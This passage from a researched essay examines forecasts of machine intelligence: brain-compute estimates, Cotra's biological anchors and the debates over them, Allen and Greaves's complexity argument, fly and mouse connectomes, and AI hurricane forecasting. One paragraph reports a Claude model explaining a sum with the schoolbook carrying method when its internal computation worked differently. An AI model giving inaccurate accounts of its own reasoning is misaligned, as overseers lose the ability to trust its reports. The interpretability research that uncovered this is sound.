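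Scaling up from the retina is the weakest step. Moravec scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but he had no evidence that larger neurons do more computing. The same chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10¹².

Moravec had already raised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he put it at 10¹² operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. In the 1980s he put it at 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he put it at 10¹⁴ and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030. The last forecast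 required a hundred times as much computing per dollar as the one before, but the date hardly changed because computers had begun to improve faster. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots with this computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

Such different estimates can produce similar dates because computer power grows exponentially:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(power needed ÷ power available)

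If computer power doubles every year, as Moravec believed in 1998, an estimate wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only 3.3 years. The two ends of Carlsmith's range, a factor of 10,000 apart, would give dates 13 years apart.

In *The Singularity*, a talk from around 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second, based on 100 trillion connections each making 200 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years, and machines to match human intelligence within thirty. He accepted that without the right software the hardware would be just "an extremely fast calculator", but he thought researchers would learn the brain's methods by scanning it in ever finer detail.

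Carlsmith's hardware prices can be used to check both forecasts. In 2020 a V100, a chip widely used for AI, cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Hardware had exceeded Moravec's forecast from the 1980s tenfold. At the same price per FLOP, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP per second, 1/2,000 of what Kurzweil had expected for roughly that time.

Moravec's forecast was right about hardware. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and the resulting machine exceeded the 10¹³ operations per second that he had once thought sufficient, but no one had the software to make it think.

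### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith compared four ways of estimating how much computing power is enough to do what a brain does:

- The mechanistic method adds up the work of the brain's parts, as in the synapse formula. It gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave it less weight, partly because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain.
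- The limit method uses a law of physics, Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. A brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 10²² bits per second.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move signals between their parts. One estimate of this type gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith did not check it in detail.

He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

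These methods can show that an amount of computing power is enough, but they don't find the minimum. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to bridge that river, but a better design might use far fewer.

He also declined to derive a date from his estimate, because training a network takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network he cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took a billion times as much.

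### Cotra's estimates of the cost of training

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when companies would be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She made six estimates of the FLOP this would take with the methods of 2020. Four of them use one formula:

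training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. She took α to be about 0.8, so doubling the parameters multiplies the number of examples by about 1.7. H is the length of one example, in seconds of experience. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes H as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

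Three of the estimates assume a neural network with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra got this number from the usual ratio of computing to parameters in existing networks, and it is close to the number of synapses in a brain. The three estimates differ only in H, which has a median of 32 seconds, nine hours or one year. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while a model learning to manage a long project might get it only at the end.

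Cotra's lifetime estimate does not use the formula. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. She multiplied this by a thousand because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, for example, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. She then ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already used without producing transformative AI, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

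The evolution estimate adds up the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a brain roughly like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

| Estimate | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
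| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The genome estimate uses the same formula as the neural-network estimates, but Cotra used the size of the human genome, about 750 million bytes, as the number of parameters. She reasoned that evolution had searched among small genomes rather than all possible large brains, so engineers might be able to do the same. But a byte of DNA is not equivalent to a parameter or to a byte of code.

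Cotra was sceptical of this estimate too. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks, and nobody knew how to build a network like that. She also pointed out that mice have about as much DNA as people. If the genome's size determined the cost, a company could have trained a model with a mouse's ability to learn new skills for about $2 million, yet no such model existed in 2020.

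To get a probability for each year, Cotra treated every estimate as a spread of possible values around its median and combined the spreads, weighting them by the probabilities in the table. For each future year, she forecast how much companies would be willing to spend on one training run and how many FLOP a dollar would buy. She also lowered the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms. The probability of having enough computing by 2036, for example, is the share of the combined spread that lies below the amount of computing a company could afford in 2036.

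Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These estimates depended heavily on her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her estimate for 2036 was 18% with her best guesses, 2% with conservative assumptions and 45% with aggressive ones.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

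Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected machine intelligence sooner than Cotra did, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that biological quantities do not constrain how much computing a differently built machine needs. The computing that went into evolution reflects how natural selection works, and engineers work differently. How much computing they need depends on how much they understand, and nobody can find out how much they will understand in 2035 by measuring a brain.

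Yudkowsky accepted that such a calculation might give a rough upper limit on the date. He denied that it could give a best guess, because researchers would keep looking for methods that needed less computation and would probably find one first. He complained that people could get 2030 or 2050 out of the same spreadsheet by changing the inputs, which suggested to him that they started with a date and chose inputs to match.

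One reply is that an upper limit is worth having. If as much computing as all of evolution did would be enough to produce machine intelligence, and companies may be able to afford that much this century, then a sceptic who expects it to take many centuries has to explain why. This is a fair defence of the calculation as an upper limit, but not of 2052 as a best guess.

Another reply is that Cotra's neural-network estimates take only the model's size from the brain and base the amount of training data on experience with real AI systems. This makes the estimates less dependent on biology, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies to the model's size, which Carlsmith's brick analogy also leaves open.

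Cotra soon moved her own forecast closer to Yudkowsky's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her main reasons, none of them a new fact about the brain, were that less capable AI might be enough to transform the world, that training on short examples might work, and that AI was improving surprisingly fast.

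Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and traced most of Cotra's error to her forecast of algorithmic progress. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that she researched this part of her model the least. Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at about 200% a year, so the same amount of computing achieves three times as much as it did a year earlier.

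Effective computing combines growth in hardware and spending with gains from algorithms. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's model implied about 3.6-fold. Starting from the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3, reaching her middle neural-network estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold. A researcher who put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of Cotra's model got 2030 as the date for machine intelligence.

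Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, for a reason unrelated to brains. But Alexander found no sign by early 2026 of the completely new approach that Yudkowsky had expected to make the calculation obsolete. Progress had come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed.

### The forecasts and the record in 2026

AI companies rarely publish the training compute of their best models, but growth rates allow a rough estimate. Training compute, not counting gains from better algorithms, has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Six years of that growth from 10²³ FLOP gives roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training runs of 2026, about 200 times the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra attributed to a brain over 32 years.

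Her six estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, so they have to be compared with effective computing, which comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁹. This is above her lifetime estimate and about 70 times below the lowest of her neural-network estimates.

She gave that lowest estimate only a 20% probability, but it now fits the record better than her higher ones. Language models learn mostly from very short examples, by predicting the next word, and AI agents built on them often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If the long-example or evolution estimate were right, transformative AI would still be nine to twelve orders of magnitude away.

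Alexander disagrees. He thinks the estimate based on seconds has been ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not generally intelligent. But Cotra's H is the length of a training example, which can be much shorter than the tasks a trained model can do. She discussed the possibility that skills learned from short examples might carry over to long tasks, and they largely have.

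Comparing parameters with synapses has worked badly as a forecast. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. That is 1% of 10¹⁴ synapses, and about 0.3% of the parameters that Cotra's neural-network estimates assume. The gap is smaller in bits, since a trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes and a brain's synapses at 4.7 bits each take up about 59.

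A model of this size also needs little computing to produce words as fast as a person talks. At two FLOP per parameter for each word, and two and a half words a second, it would need less than 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is below Carlsmith's entire range. Many large models need even less, because they use only some of their parameters for each word. These numbers show that a network can do a lot of intellectual work with far fewer adjustable parts than a brain has synapses, though they don't show that such a model equals a brain.

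A correct forecast would not prove that the brain is the right yardstick. Kurzweil's date may turn out to be right even though his calculation was wrong by a factor of 2,000 about the hardware that $1,000 would buy. His thirty years would end in about 2031, close to the corrected model's date of 2030.

Exponential growth also makes the choice of yardstick much less important than it seems. If effective computing kept growing 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it would pass Cotra's lifetime estimate in 2025 and her evolution estimate in 2037. The two estimates are 13 orders of magnitude apart, yet any number between them, even one with no connection to the brain, gives a date within those 12 years. A correct date would therefore mainly confirm the growth forecast.

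Some forecasters have since based their estimates on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed to automate programming from the length of the coding tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person.

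## Does a complex brain mean slow progress?

Forecasts based on computing power assume that the right software will exist by the time the hardware is fast enough. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this assumption in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 essay in MIT Technology Review. They were criticizing Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, when machines would far exceed human intelligence. They accepted that this might happen one day and disputed only the date, mainly because the brain is so hard to understand.

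### The essay's premises

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, broke the essay down into premises in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Machines that surpass people need better software as well as faster hardware.
2. To get that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Progress on all three routes is irregular, and the complexity brake slows it further.

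Therefore the singularity will not arrive by 2045.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and Kurzweil had said much the same about hardware without software. Most of the essay defends the third premise. Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain in time, and they saw no sign of that happening. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their description of scientific progress as slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight". Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan shows how the parts fit together but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight. They also thought AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and wasn't improving exponentially.

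The brake is supposed to slow all of this work. In the passage that Kling quotes, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They write that evolution and the environment have refined each of the brain's circuits individually, and that scientists find more variation the closer they look. They conclude that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more".

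Allen and Greaves also made the stronger claim that the software requires a "prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (extracted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011). If so, building from scratch isn't really a separate route, because it also depends on brain science advancing first.

### A brake with no speed

Brain research keeps uncovering new detail, but this need not slow the research, because better instruments may reveal the detail faster. A good theory can also make a subject simpler. One reader replied to Kling that the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

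Even a real slowdown would not produce a date. AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves gave no comparable measures of how far brain science and AI had to go, or how fast they were moving. Suppose that researchers must work through n levels of understanding, that the first takes t years, and that each level takes r times as long as the one before:

total time = t × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = t × (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1)

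If the first level takes five years and each later one takes 20% longer than the one before, progress slows as the brake describes. Researchers starting in 2011 would finish three levels in 2029, five in 2048 and ten in 2141. With these figures, whether the singularity comes before 2045 depends on the number of levels. Allen and Greaves gave no estimate of that number, of how long the first level takes or of how much longer each later one takes.

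### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. His more substantial answers are in the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*.

Ray Kurzweil argued that the brain's circuits cannot all be unique, because the genome is far too small to specify so much variety. Chance and experience can still make circuits differ, but engineers don't have to design those differences one by one, so the variation that Allen and Greaves pointed to is a poor measure of how much work remains.

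Kurzweil also pointed to the brain's repeated modules, including about a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex. If the modules are similar enough, researchers who understood one would understand a good deal about the others.

Kurzweil also said that Allen and Greaves had misread his plan. He wanted researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the modules connect, then use what they found as inspiration for AI, not to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He added that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This remark damages the essay's argument more than his points about repetition do, because it means that AI research doesn't have to wait for brain science.

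Kurzweil's defence of exponential trends is weaker. Allen and Greaves had objected that such trends are not physical laws, and he replied by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although each molecule moves at random. But a gas is predictable because it has so many molecules. If N molecules move independently, their average typically fluctuates by a fraction of about 1/√N. With 10²² molecules, roughly the number in a litre of air, that is one part in 100 billion. If progress in a field depends on 25 independent breakthroughs, the same formula gives 20%, and breakthroughs are rarely independent. The comparison may suit the price of computing, which reflects many small improvements, but Allen and Greaves had doubts mainly about software.

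### A chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) rejected the essay's starting point and argued that engineers can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. An experiment on a computer chip later partly supported his view.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already removed the casing of a nearly identical chip with acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting diagram was accurate enough to simulate every transistor and run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring diagram and a complete record of the chip's activity, far more than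 neuroscientists have for any brain. They treated the three games as behaviours and tried several standard methods:

- They disabled each transistor in turn, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 were each essential to just one game, but there is no such thing as a Donkey Kong transistor. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need.
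- They looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as researchers look for neurons that respond to light. They found some with a strong response, but knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed were not directly involved in setting the brightness.
- An algorithm sorted some of the transistors into types by their connections. The chip has only one physical type of transistor.
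- They averaged the activity in different regions and found rhythms much like brain waves. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
- They reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. This was correct, but it gave little idea of how the chip processes information.

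Electrical engineering students learn that transistors form logic gates, logic gates form adders, and adders are part of the arithmetic unit. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording were cautious about applying their result to brains. Neurons are much more varied than transistors and have far more inputs, and evolution doesn't design things the way engineers do. The simulated games only got as far as starting up, so the data left out much of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods rather than the difficulty of the chip, and thought neuroscientists could understand a processor with better theories and with experiments that isolate one operation at a time.

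Their results show that the effort of deciphering a finished device is a poor guide to the effort of designing one, since a small team had designed this chip in a few years. Allen and Greaves had suggested that a computer is easier to understand than a brain because its transistors are identical, but identical transistors did not make this chip easy to decipher.

The experiment also partly supports Cannon, because the simulation ran perfectly even though the analyses failed. But it ran only because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Copying a brain requires similar knowledge about neurons and synapses, or at least a good approximation, so the bird analogy still partly holds.

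### Building without understanding

Large language models are a better counterexample to Allen and Greaves than the chip, whose designers understood it. The engineers who build these models understand the short program that trains them but can't explain most of what the trained parameters do. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that the more complex artificial networks were still opaque. They suggested that the brain may be hard to understand for the same reason, if it too learns by gradually reducing some kind of error.

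Researchers have since made some progress in understanding how models work. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Part of the model estimated the answer while another part worked out the last digit. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The team said its technique gave a satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. The company had released the model months earlier, before anybody knew how it did addition.

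People can write software that does much intellectual work without first understanding human cognition. The abilities machines still lack may require that understanding, as someone who agrees with Allen and Greaves could argue. But the brain's complexity is no evidence that they do, since the brain was just as complex before machines gained the abilities they have now.

Understanding something doesn't make it easy to build. Physicists have known since the late 1930s how stars release energy by fusing hydrogen, but engineers still haven't built a commercial fusion power station.

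### Byrnes on the brain's simple functions

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that the brain is probably too intricate for anyone to explain fully, but thinks AI researchers can borrow its main ideas fairly soon. Brain-inspired AI, in his sense, would use the brain's high-level methods of learning and representing information without copying its neurons.

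Byrnes starts with a circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in 1996 using artificial evolution. The circuit could tell two tones apart with only 37 logic gates, apparently by exploiting electrical side effects that engineers normally avoid, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes expects brains to be full of similar tricks, because neurons have many more side effects for evolution to exploit.

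A circuit may do something simple even when its mechanism is hard to understand. Byrnes's best example is the lobster's gut circuit, which produces a regular rhythm. Decades of research have not fully explained how the circuit works, but a programmer can produce such a rhythm with a single line of code. Byrnes thinks that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and write ordinary software that does the same.

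This leads him to the odd conclusion that the key principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know which human abilities they are trying to explain, such as holding conversations and inventing technology. But any detail of the worm's neurons might be an accident, or an adaptation to something that happens once every five generations, and researchers would struggle to tell which.

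Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cerebral cortex and which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less sure about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where he thinks many instincts reside. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, and no simple rule would describe such an instinct. He calls his expectation of brain-inspired AGI within a few decades a gut feeling, and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

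Byrnes also took an example of unexplained behaviour in simple systems from the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find how much a very small computer program can do before it stops. In 2024, researchers settled the five-state case, the smallest that was open when he wrote. This result counts a little against his view that some mechanisms will stay inscrutable, but it doesn't affect his case for building AI, which doesn't depend on anyone explaining the mechanisms.

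The lobster's rhythm is an unusually easy case, though. Nobody can write a short rule for what a person does in a conversation, so Byrnes has to assume that the learning procedure is simple even if its results aren't. Language models support this assumption, since a few hundred lines of code can train one. However, Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules but have barely explored training signals, which determine what a system learns to do. Evolution may have built many specialised signals of this kind into the brain, which would make them similar to the instincts that Byrnes finds hardest to understand. If AI turns out to need them, its progress could still have to wait for brain science.

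### The brake and the brain maps

If brain science gets harder as scientists learn more, it should slow down. Progress in understanding is hard to measure, but researchers can count the results in one branch of the field, connectomics, which maps every neuron and synapse in all or part of a nervous system. The finished map is called a connectome.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
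| *C. elegans* worm | 1986 | 302 | about 7,000 |
| Brain of a female fruit fly | 2024 | about 139,000 | about 50 million |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | about 84,000 | about 523 million |
| Brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly | 2026 | about 166,700 | more than 300 million |
| Human brain, for comparison | no map | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

In 1971, Gerry Rubin, a senior author of the male fly map, joined the laboratory that mapped the worm. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that his colleagues had bought a giant computer for the task, but realised after about two years that it was nowhere near powerful enough. They printed photographs instead and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers, publishing the map 15 years after Rubin arrived. Mapping the male fly took about four years, according to The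 New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives its neuron count as 166,700. The mapping rate therefore rose from about 20 neurons a year to about 42,000.

Most of the speed came from AI. After an electron microscope imaged the tissue, one program filled in the small gaps between blocks and another traced each neuron through the volume, while people corrected the errors. In this case, AI that was built with little detailed knowledge of the brain has sped up brain science, whereas Allen and Greaves expected progress in AI to depend on advances in brain science.

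In *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*, Rivera (2024) reported the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to simulate the whole brain. They used the same very simple model for every neuron, and relied on the wiring and on predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly start to feed. This is evidence, at least for simple reflexes, against Allen and Greaves's view that copying a brain requires a good understanding of how its parts behave.

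In June 2026 researchers published a map that joined a female fly's brain to its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. They found that local circuits control many of the fly's actions, with no single command centre in the brain (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). Researchers could compare the sexes using the map of the male, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented for Google in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. According to The New Indian Express, about 90% of the neurons found only in males expressed one of two genes, *doublesex* and *fruitless*. The differences between the sexes tended to be in areas that combine information and make decisions.

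Counting synapses is harder than counting neurons. The male fly's synapse count is about six times that of the 2024 map, but its neuron count is only about 20% higher, so much of the gap in synapses must come from how the teams detected and counted them.

The mouse map covers about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, but it has more synapses than either fly map. In 1979 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of an impossible request. The 2025 map came close to meeting it. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. They found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other and that inhibitory neurons targeted particular types of cell, but they did not find out how the cortex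 learns to see.

Understanding has lagged behind mapping elsewhere too. Scientists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years and are still working out how the wiring produces the animal's behaviour. Byrnes quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience, on a similar case in flies. Scientists had argued for half a century over two models of how neurons detect motion. In 2017 they mapped the relevant circuit, including which synapses excite and which inhibit, but the map still didn't show which model was right. A wiring diagram also records one animal at one moment, and scientists will need many more diagrams to learn how much healthy brains differ.

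### Which routes the brake still affects

The brake is most plausible for the first route, a detailed understanding of the human brain. Researchers can collect wiring diagrams thousands of times faster than they could in the 1970s, but their explanations of how brains work have improved far more slowly. Allen and Greaves were probably right to doubt that a detailed understanding would be complete by 2045, although this slow progress doesn't prove that understanding gets harder with each discovery.

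Copying a human brain also looks unlikely by 2045, mainly because of its size. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article on the male fly, describes a synapse-level map of the human brain as far beyond current methods. Researchers are now working on the brain of a larval zebrafish. From the worm in 1986 to the male fly in 2026, the largest complete map grew about 550-fold, or one doubling every 4.4 years. At that rate, a complete human map would arrive around 2109. If the trend starts instead with a 2020 map of about 25,000 fly neurons, the doubling time is 2.2 years and the date is about 2068. Both dates are after 2045, but each estimate relies on only two data points, and AI could greatly speed up the work. Even with a complete map, a copy would need to include how synapses change as a person learns, which a single map doesn't record.

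The essay gives no good reason, however, to think that the brain's complexity slows attempts to build an equivalent from scratch. Engineers have made a lot of progress this way with language models, without understanding how people think or even how their own models do. Allen and Greaves needed all three routes to be slow, because any one of them would be enough to produce machine intelligence.

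## Is the brain too complex to model or to reproduce by learning?

If Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is real, machine intelligence will come late. Other sceptics argue that it will never come, or would take an unrealistic amount of time. Of their two most developed arguments, one appeals to structural complexity, or how intricate a thing is, and the other to computational complexity, or how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size.

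### Intricate things and hard problems

Suppose someone has a list of n numbers and wants to know whether any two are equal. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 steps, or 4,950 for 100 numbers. If they instead want to know whether some selection of the numbers adds up to a given total, there are 2ⁿ selections to try. For 100 numbers, a computer that tried a billion selections a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

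Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The selection problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no fast method for it exists.

NP-hardness describes only the worst cases, though, and some lists are easy. If every number is larger than all the smaller ones combined, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, one can start with the largest and take each number that still fits into the remaining total. That takes 100 steps for 100 numbers.

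A problem about a very simple object, such as a list of 100 numbers, can be very hard, and a problem about an intricate object may be easy. Evidence that the brain is intricate is therefore not evidence that building something equally intelligent is computationally hard.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

An AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the boldest argument from structural complexity. They claim that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of even a crow. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in their second edition. Slightly simplified, it runs:

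1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Therefore AGI is impossible.

They distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They mostly mean the third kind. Their example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this for all programs.

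The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They review the existing types of mathematical model and argue that each one fails. At best, this shows that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, not that nobody ever could. To support the stronger claim, they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist, but these opinions are not a proof.

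Rapaport also points out that their definition of a complex system comes close to assuming the conclusion. They define it as a system that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology. This makes the fourth premise true almost automatically, but the fifth then needs much more support than evidence that the brain has many different parts that interact in complicated ways.

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is weak because the laws of physics forbid perpetual motion in nature as well as in engineering, but they allow intelligent physical systems, since brains exist. Something else might still prevent people from building an intelligent machine.

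Some of their claims about language are easier to check. They argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation, and that such a network would, for example, miss puns and answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Language models now usually handle both. Rapaport noted that people miss puns too, and he said in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already responded appropriately, though he didn't think it understood what it wrote.

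One of their technical reasons is that a complex system's behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history. This is a problem for very simple statistical models, but a language model can use thousands of earlier words to predict the next one.

### A model that learned to predict hurricanes

Landgrebe and Smith call turbulence one of the simplest complex systems. The atmosphere is full of turbulence, so weather forecasting is a good test of their fourth premise.

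Google DeepMind (2026) published a model in *Nature* in August that predicts the path, strength and wind structure of tropical cyclones, including hurricanes. The researchers trained it on global weather data and records of past cyclones, according to the abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. It generates many possible scenarios for the next 15 days. On cyclones from 2023 to 2025, it gave an average of at least a day more warning than the leading models already in use. Google's *Ask a Scientist* equates this gain with about a decade of earlier progress.

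Traditional models solve equations for the motion and heat of the air. DeepMind's model learns patterns from data instead. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, describe an earlier version of the approach, which they trained to minimise a standard score for forecasts at individual locations:

score = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

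Here y is the weather that occurred, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model's forecast. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the truth, and the second reduces the penalty when the forecast is spread over a range of outcomes. Suppose the wind turns out to be 50 knots. A forecast of exactly 40 scores 10. A forecast that gives 40 and 60 equal chances scores 5, which is better.

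The training score treated each location separately, but the model also learned how weather at different places varies together. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found something similar for wind and pressure within cyclones. It also found that recent AI models can locate cyclones more accurately than traditional models, though they still make systematic errors in cyclone strength and estimate their own uncertainty poorly.

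The models have performed well in real hurricane seasons too. In a preliminary comparison over 13 Atlantic storms, DeepMind's five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, while those of the main US physics-based model missed by 360 (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). In October 2026, traditional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The forecasters KJZZ interviewed didn't know why the model was right, and some were uneasy about it.

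The model still depends on traditional forecasting. A US National Hurricane Center official told the news agency AFP that the baseline on which AI models trained came from physics-based models (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). But those older models were useful too, so they also count against the claim that nobody can model a complex system well enough to use the model in technology.

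### Prediction and emulation

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that predicting a system isn't the same as emulating it. A hurricane forecast covers a limited set of quantities for about two weeks, and it doesn't produce a hurricane. They also argue that any approximation of a complex system will diverge exponentially from reality.

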